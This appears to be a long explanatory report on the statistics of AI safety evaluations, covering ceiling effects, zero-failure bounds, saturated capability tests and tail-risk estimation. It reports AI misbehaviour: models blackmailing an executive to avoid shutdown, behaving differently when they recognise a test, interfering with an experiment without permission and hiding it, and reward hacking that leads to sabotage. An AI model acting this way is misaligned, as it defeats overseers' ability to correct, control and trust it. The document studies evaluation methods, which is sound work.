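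Counting only perfect scores can miss a ceiling effect. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* examines a questionnaire that measures patients' satisfaction with anti-clotting treatment. In that study, 10.3% of patients scored the maximum of 75 points, which is within the 15% limit for perfect scores. But 43.1% scored above 69, too close to the top for the questionnaire to reliably detect further improvement.

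The same count works for AI models if enough of them have taken the test. Again, it is safer to count every model near the top, such as those above 95%, than only those with perfect scores. For a single model on a graded test, testers can instead count the tasks with perfect scores, as Shah did.

On a pass/fail test, it helps to count the items that every model passes, because they add the same amount to every score and so can't separate the models. In the 400-item example, the best model fails 12 prompts and the fifth-best fails 20, so at most 32 prompts distinguish them.

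Which prompts the models fail also matters, but the saturation index doesn't account for this. If the best model's 12 failures are all among the other model's 20, there are eight prompts on which only the best model succeeded and none on which only the other did. Two equally safe models would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the failures do not overlap, the split is 20 to 12, which would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Two tests with identical averages can therefore give quite different evidence of a difference between the models, and a developer with the item-by-item results can check this in minutes.

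Testers can also run the test again. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a model that grades the answers can score the same answer differently. If a model's score moves by two points between runs, a two-point lead over another model in one run is weak evidence that it is better. Repeating the same items does not show how much the result depends on the choice of items, so testers also need a standard error that takes the number of items into account. Readers often have neither figure. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

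### VERA-MH, a test that started near its ceiling

VERA-MH is a safety test for chatbots that talk to people who may be suicidal. The mental-health company Spring Health released it in October 2025. One language model plays a user with a set personality and level of risk, the chatbot under test replies, and another language model, the judge, rates the conversation on five aspects of safety. A larger share of "Best Practice" ratings means a safer chatbot.

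Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) reported in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that the first three chatbots they tested scored "close to the top" and that the test might soon saturate completely. The scores for individual aspects show more room for improvement than this suggests. Claude Opus got the best rating for detecting risk in 85.7% of conversations, but for asking direct questions about the risk, the judge rated 34.3% of conversations as a missed opportunity or neutral.

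Much of the crowding seems to have come from the judge. When clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour in an earlier set of 75 conversations, 46% of their ratings were "Best Practice", compared with 88% of the judge's. Another 7% of the clinicians' ratings were "Actively Damaging", a rating the judge never gave. The clinicians' ratings were also an uncertain standard, since they disagreed with one another in 57% of comparisons. But an average of the judge's ratings alone would have hidden every case that a clinician considered damaging.

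Spring Health then rewrote the scoring guide as a series of narrow questions. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tried the new version on 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

| Rating | Judge | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Best Practice | 27.8% | 30.7% |
| Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm | 36.0% | 33.6% |
| High Potential for Harm | 21.8% | 23.9% |
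| Not Relevant | 14.4% | 11.9% |

The judge's ratings now covered the whole scale and closely matched the clinicians' ratings. Half of the conversations got the worst rating for failing to confirm whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The chatbots and the scoring guide differed from those in the first trial, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the judge's share of top ratings fell by 60 percentage points and the clinicians' by only 15, which suggests that the early judge was too lenient. Even the new judges missed 15% to 23% of what clinicians rated as potentially harmful.

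Later results also suggest that chatbots have not reached the test's ceiling. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) reports "meaningful differences" between major models. Mathew, in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, says that the company's own chatbot scored 76 out of 100, then 82 after changes, and that general-purpose chatbots scored lower. Mathew is the company's chief product officer, so the ranking needs independent confirmation, but the company has no obvious reason to understate its own chatbot's score.

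Simulating more difficult users could create more headroom. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by another company, Mpathic, in which leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. VERA-MH includes users who are meant to be guarded about their feelings, but Bentley and colleagues found that clinicians' ratings of how open the simulated users were matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. The test may therefore not reliably produce its hardest cases.

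The evidence on repeat-run noise is incomplete. When the same judge rated the same 90 conversations five times, its ratings agreed almost perfectly, at 0.92 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge is consistent, but a fresh run of VERA-MH also generates new conversations, which may go differently. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, increased the number of simulated users from 10 to 100 and recommend two conversations with each. They believe this is enough to handle the variation, and planned to publish a separate analysis of how stable the ratings are.

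## What a result of zero failures shows

A failure rate of 0% on a behaviour test sets an upper limit on how often the model fails, but it cannot show how far below that limit the true rate is.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. This limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

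Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" for medical research in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million prompts without a failure.

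The figure of 5,700 is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds can be counterproductive when people use them in further calculations, and recommends working with the whole range of plausible rates. But with no failures, the estimate depends heavily on what the tester assumed beforehand. If the tester assumed that every failure rate was equally likely, the average estimate after 520 prompts without a failure is 0.19%, or about 1,900 harmful answers in a million. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half as many.

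### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. If p₁ is a worrying rate and p₀ an acceptable one, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is:

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds of the worrying rate by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ of 1 is no evidence either way, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Kaur works at APIsec, a security company that may have an interest in how people value such tests, but readers can check the derivation by hand.

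A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 as one that fails on 0.05%, because (0.999/0.9995)^520 is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 44% after seeing no failures. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%.

Kaur also calculates how many clean prompts a developer would need to meet various standards. Here the acceptable rate is always half the worrying one:

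| Standard | Worrying rate 1% | Worrying rate 0.1% | Worrying rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the worrying rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with the worrying rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of the worrying rate fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

AdvBench has enough prompts to meet all three standards for a 1% failure rate, but not enough to meet any of them for a 0.1% rate. Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Testers would need about 4,670 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate.

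Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the largest change in the odds that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, finding zero failures cannot halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other evidence for harms that rare instead of building larger benchmarks. Nobody knows which categories of harm are that rare, so it is hard to say where this advice applies.

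The ratio also depends on which failure rate counts as acceptable. If a 0.1% failure rate is compared with a rate of zero, 520 prompts without a failure give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77. A developer who reports a likelihood ratio therefore has to state both rates.

One failure can be stronger evidence than a clean result, meaning no failures. With 520 prompts and candidate failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30. If the lower rate is always half the higher one, the two results are equally strong when the higher rate is 0.133%, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. A single failure is the stronger evidence only below that rate.

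A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five of 520 prompts, so even a single failure is evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1%. A clean result is stronger evidence for the same conclusion. If the worrying rate is again compared with half that rate, a single failure counts against the model only when the worrying rate is below about 0.27%, and a clean result outweighs that failure only when the worrying rate is above 0.133%. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, and no number of clean prompts can prove that it can't.

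### Procedures that separate safe from unsafe models

The same formula applies when skilled or automated attackers try to break a model. Here p₁ is the chance that a whole attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and p₀ is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds.

Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A safe model is then nine times as likely to survive as an unsafe one, so if a model survives, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to get as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

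If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, surviving it provides no evidence of safety, because both kinds of model survive equally often. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns together provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failed campaign that separates the two kinds well. Estimating how much evidence a failed campaign provides therefore requires its success rate on safe models as well as on unsafe ones.

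Kaur's rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Testers could estimate the first by attacking a positive control, such as a model with a planted fault. To estimate the second, they need a model they already know is acceptably safe. They also have to count trials correctly, because 100 messages from an expert are a single trial if each message depends on the reply to the last.

### Prompts, samples and graders

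Real prompts are rarely independent, because test writers often produce many variations on one template. If prompts come in groups of m and answers within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent prompts, and the upper limit after a clean result would rise from 0.6% to 1.1%. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, the limit would be about 2%. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a clean run because every answer has the same score, so they would have to estimate it from models that sometimes fail.

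Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with five answers to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced an answer that the graders considered more harmful than a standard refusal, a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt. The card does not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which would be more useful because users receive individual answers.

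The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is weak evidence about attacks, because the real queries came from ordinary use and a benchmark of attacks should differ from them.

A model that shows no failures when tested on one wording of a harmful request can still fail often on a paraphrase. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used the model Grok 3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst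 paraphrase.

Finally, the limit covers only failures that the grader recognises. If a grader misses half of them, the upper limit on the true rate after 520 clean prompts is about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. The first VERA-MH judge, for example, never rated anything as damaging, although clinicians did.

### A test stuck at zero

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic's blackmail scenario is an example of how that assumption can fail.

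The scenario comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of 2025 experiments in which AI agents in simulated workplaces could take harmful actions. The model works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the evaluation, meaning it never blackmails anyone.

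*From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong post, describes tests of 22 models on blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 0% to 1% of cases under every set of instructions, even when the prompt said that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 misbehaved in 100% of cases in the murder scenario. The scenarios can therefore still detect a model that misbehaves, but they can hardly distinguish the newest Claude and GPT models from one another or show whether a new safety measure improves them.

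Some of the zeros are also better evidence than others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of Anthropic's post, reports that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the test. In experiments with the older Sonnet 4, the best version of this training cut the average rate of misbehaviour on three scenarios from 22% to about 1%, but did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated audit.

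Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test and Opus 4.5 never did, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often in situations unlike its training. The test missed this difference because both models scored at or near zero. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 or later models on near-copies of the test, so their zeros are more informative. Kutasov and colleagues still describe the zero for Opus 4.5 as a result on the current tests, not a guarantee of safety.

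The models may also recognise the scenario as a test. Anthropic withheld the full results on these scenarios from its system card for Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested. The company did not trust the model's behaviour in these scenarios to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

A later experiment on Sonnet 4.5 supports this concern. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how researchers identified patterns of internal activity associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they switched these patterns off and reran the blackmail scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* gives the count as 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from zero. The share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested fell from 71% to 3%.

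By the rule of three, 180 runs without blackmail would put an upper limit of about 1.7% on the blackmail rate, but that limit applies only while the model can recognise the test. The 7% rate with the patterns switched off makes the original zero much weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It does not estimate how often the unaltered model would resort to blackmail in a real company, since switching off the patterns may have affected more than the model's awareness of the test.

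New scenarios can also raise failure rates above zero. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 models in a simulated AI company where the agent had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Opus 4.5 interfered with the experiment without permission in eight of 20 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in two. Both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and kept it secret in 11 of them.

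Ten of the 12 models never interfered secretly, but with only 20 runs each, any of them could still have a rate of up to 14%. Pooling the ten models' 200 runs would lower that limit to 1.5%, but only by assuming that they all have the same rate. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted them against particular models, so they warn against using the results to rank models or to estimate how often such behaviour happens in real use.

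### Measuring chances instead of counting failures

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. This chance can differ a lot between two models that both refuse, so testers can measure it to compare the models even when neither failed in the test.

Angell and colleagues showed this with 313 harmful requests and five models. They first recorded one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the likeliest next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

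| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with a harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models looked almost equally safe after one try per request but very different after 10,000. Some answers graded as harmful may have been harmless. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests after 10,000 tries each. But the grader used for both models flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so such errors probably don't explain most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the grader handles the two models' refusals differently.

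In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures in a deployment much larger than the test. For each query, they calculated the "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They based their predictions on how the highest of these probabilities grew as the number of queries increased.

The method assumes that −log(−log p) for the most dangerous queries rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so it should shrink by a third again with each further factor of ten. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the top 0.01% and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for the top 0.001%. A developer who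 tested 1,000 queries and probably saw no failures could therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values.

The same forecast can estimate how many queries will exceed a given chance of failure, or the overall chance of at least one harmful answer. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

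Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

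Most of these results concern the probability that a model produces one specific text, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. That probability doesn't include answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, and the forecasts still worked fairly well. The researchers did not test deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, or ones where users ask different kinds of questions. The forecasts could also be too optimistic if attackers change their approach after seeing a model's refusals.

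When harmful answers are rare, ordinary sampling needs a large number of answers to find one. To reduce that number, Angell and colleagues alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it is more likely to give harmful answers, and sample from the copy instead. They count each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the copy, so an answer 1,000 times more likely from the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

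Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, developed a method that needs only prompts and answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and generates similar ones. Repeating this breaks one very small probability into a series of larger ones that are easier to estimate. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level of severity, and a tenth of those reach the second, the chance of reaching the second level is 1%.

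The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, including in tests on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, those tests measured excessively long answers, which have an obvious scale of severity. A refusal test would need a grader that can tell a firm refusal from one that came close to complying. The prompts also come from a mathematical model of word combinations. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

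## Dangerous-capability tests that the strongest models pass

A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring. If a model fails at tasks easier than a harmful act, its developer can argue that the model could not carry out the act either. Developers call a test used this way a rule-out test, and for several years they relied on such tests to justify releasing new models.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a set of AI research tasks that Anthropic had used as a test of dangerous capability. Failing them showed that a model lacked skills it would probably need to speed up AI research dramatically. Mythos Preview and other recent models passed the thresholds on all but one of the tasks, so Anthropic concluded that the set no longer provided evidence that a model was below the dangerous level.

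### What a pass leaves unknown

A model that lacks a skill needed for a harmful act cannot perform the act, but a model that has the skill may still lack others it needs. Failing a test does not always show that a model lacks the skill, since it may have refused the task or had too little computing time.

Likelihood ratios, which Kaur used for clean results, also show how a rule-out test becomes less informative as harmless models improve. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would pass a test. A failure then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 16, and a pass multiplies them by 4.75. If harmless models improve until 95% of them pass too, neither result changes the odds.

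This can happen long before scores reach 100%, because the pass mark may be low. Removing the upper limit on the score does not help either. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, the model must speed up a program, and a 300-fold speed-up counts as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard tools, and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. These scores still separate the two models, but nobody knows how large a speed-up would indicate that a model could replace human researchers.

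Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The article also gives an early example from biology. LAB-Bench, a set of research tasks, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access.

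### Biology since early 2025

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. The test was therefore of little use for ruling out expert-level knowledge, even though o3 scored less than half the maximum.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model. It called the step precautionary and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg quote this statement in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the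 research group Epoch AI. They looked at the biology tests of eight AI developers and found that public benchmarks were saturating rapidly.

Anthropic's own cards show what happened to the scores after that:

| Test (higher is more dangerous) | Level Anthropic considers notable | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 | 0.483 | 0.574 | 0.58 |
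| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

By September, all three scores were above the notable level and were no longer rising consistently. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than Mythos Preview on the second long task, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as generally more capable than previous models.

The Virology Capabilities Test cannot reliably rank recent models. Anthropic updated its software for the test during 2026, and the order of two models reversed. With the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

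Low scores are not always reassuring. On another automated biology test, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores reflect what would work in a laboratory.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. Averaging over all the tasks would make those gains look smaller.

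### Cybersecurity since early 2025

Britain's AI Security Institute has a set of expert-level hacking challenges that no model had solved before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved 73% of them in the institute's 2026 tests, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. By late 2025, David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing firm Armadin, had dismissed the public benchmarks as "totally saturated" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Slater's company sells an alternative to them, but developers' own results also suggest that they are saturated.

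Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored nearly 100% on Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, in February 2026. Anthropic also wrote in the card that the model had saturated most of its automated evaluations, and that they "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" the next level of autonomy, ASL-4 (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026).

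The institute had meanwhile built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. The attack on one of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, so the institute then built harder networks.

The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger defences and, unlike The Last Ones, no route in that the designers planted on purpose. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

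| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range went from a floor effect with GPT-5.6 Sol to a ceiling effect with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Its pass rate completely separates those two models but cannot distinguish between the two Astra models. Only the times and costs show that the newer Astra model is better. The results also give little evidence of how much harder a network either Astra model could break into.

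By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range at 78% or more. Its success rate against real companies could be much lower, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

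The security firm Irregular found a sharp increase in capability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in its broader assessment, but easier tests made the increase look much smaller. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the individual network-attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 94%.

### From "cannot rule out" to a positive finding

OpenAI's safety policy has two upper levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development.

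OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion 25 days later, declaring that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, before this decision, the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known security flaws. The company worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Experts also set the model to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

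Passing one of these tests is strong evidence of dangerous capability, because the task is close to the dangerous act itself and a harmless model would rarely succeed. The limits of that capability are still open to dispute. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but the two companies may not mean the same thing by "hardened".

This approach is harder to use in biology. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a browser on an isolated computer, but they cannot have it help build a weapon to see whether the weapon works, so they have to use indirect evidence.

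### Experts, trials and staff surveys

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological risk. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats its recent models as CB-1 and judges that none has reached CB-2.

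That judgement relies heavily on expert ratings. In April 2026, more than a dozen specialists worked with Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. A 4 means it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert gave a 4. Anthropic would take it as a serious sign of CB-2 if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave that score. In September, the biologists' median for Mythos 5.1 was again 2, while two chemists gave it a 3 and a third gave it a 0.

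Experts can notice weaknesses that an automated test would miss, such as poor judgement about which plans are feasible. But nobody knows how often they would give a 4 to a model that had reached CB-2, because there is no such model to test the procedure on. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but criticises the evidence. The panel may have had fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

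Trials with human participants measure how much a model helps someone in practice. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure, and graders counted up to 18 critical errors in each. Participants averaged 4.3 errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Both averages are well above the 1.8 that Anthropic would consider notable, so the trial can still detect improvement.

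With only 10 to 12 people per model, though, the trial is not precise enough to rank successive models. In an earlier trial, participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using its successor, but they had an extra day. Writing a protocol is also easier than doing the laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues tested directly with novices.

In another, less reassuring Anthropic exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those without. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. This is close to the ability that defines CB-2, although five teams working on a defensive problem are weak evidence.

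For AI research, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its own staff. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not follow up. Staff know the work well, but the survey is weak evidence in either direction because answers can change after respondents talk to their employer.

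Anthropic also tracked a combined index of many benchmarks. It reasoned that if progress had not accelerated, AI could not be accelerating it. But the index had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison started, so this check could not rule out the danger either. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research, based on interviews with the people involved, and acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly. The index was also uncertain for Mythos Preview because few benchmarks were hard enough for that model.

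### Switching on safeguards regardless

A developer can reply that a pass is informative enough if it triggers strong safeguards, because the exact level of danger then matters less. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place. In August, OpenAI similarly restricted Astra's network access, added monitoring and paused some internal uses before it knew whether the model was Critical.

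This works well when there is one decision to make and the safeguards are adequate. It avoids a long argument over evidence that may never be clear, and the main harm from a false alarm is inconvenience to legitimate users.

It works less well when a developer has to choose between levels of safeguard. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, passed the tests relevant to CB-1, but those results could not show whether it needed protections designed for a more serious threat. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company still restricted access to some of the model's biology abilities, and did the same for Mythos 5.1. Applying the strictest safeguards to every model also has drawbacks. OpenAI warns that its extra checks can interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security research.

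More dangerous models also need stronger safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each successful attempt gives an attacker much more help than before, a lower success rate may not reduce the total harm. A saturated capability test cannot show how much more help the attacker gets.

Developers also choose safeguards by comparing models. In July 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same protections as the earlier Opus 4.8 because it judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. The Virology Capabilities Test could not support that judgement because which of the two models scored higher depended on the software version, so Anthropic needed other evidence.

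Such comparisons are easier when one model is clearly weaker than the other. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because it scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning is reasonable, but it assumes that Mythos 5 was also below the threshold, so if that judgement was wrong, the one about Sonnet 5 could be too.

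## Models that tested alike and later behaved differently

Two models can get the same score on a safety test and later behave differently for at least four reasons besides chance. The task may have been too easy or too hard to show a difference between them, which is a ceiling or floor effect. The test may not have covered the behaviour that later caused trouble. A model may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better or worse as a result. Or the conditions may have changed, as when a model that behaves well alone starts working alongside other models.

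These causes need different remedies. Harder items help with a ceiling effect, but if a test leaves out the relevant behaviour, harder versions of the same items will give the same false reassurance. Most of the well-documented cases are not ceiling effects.

### Controlled studies

Experiments give the clearest evidence about causes because the researchers decide what changes. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks, where it learned reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The model then began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage.

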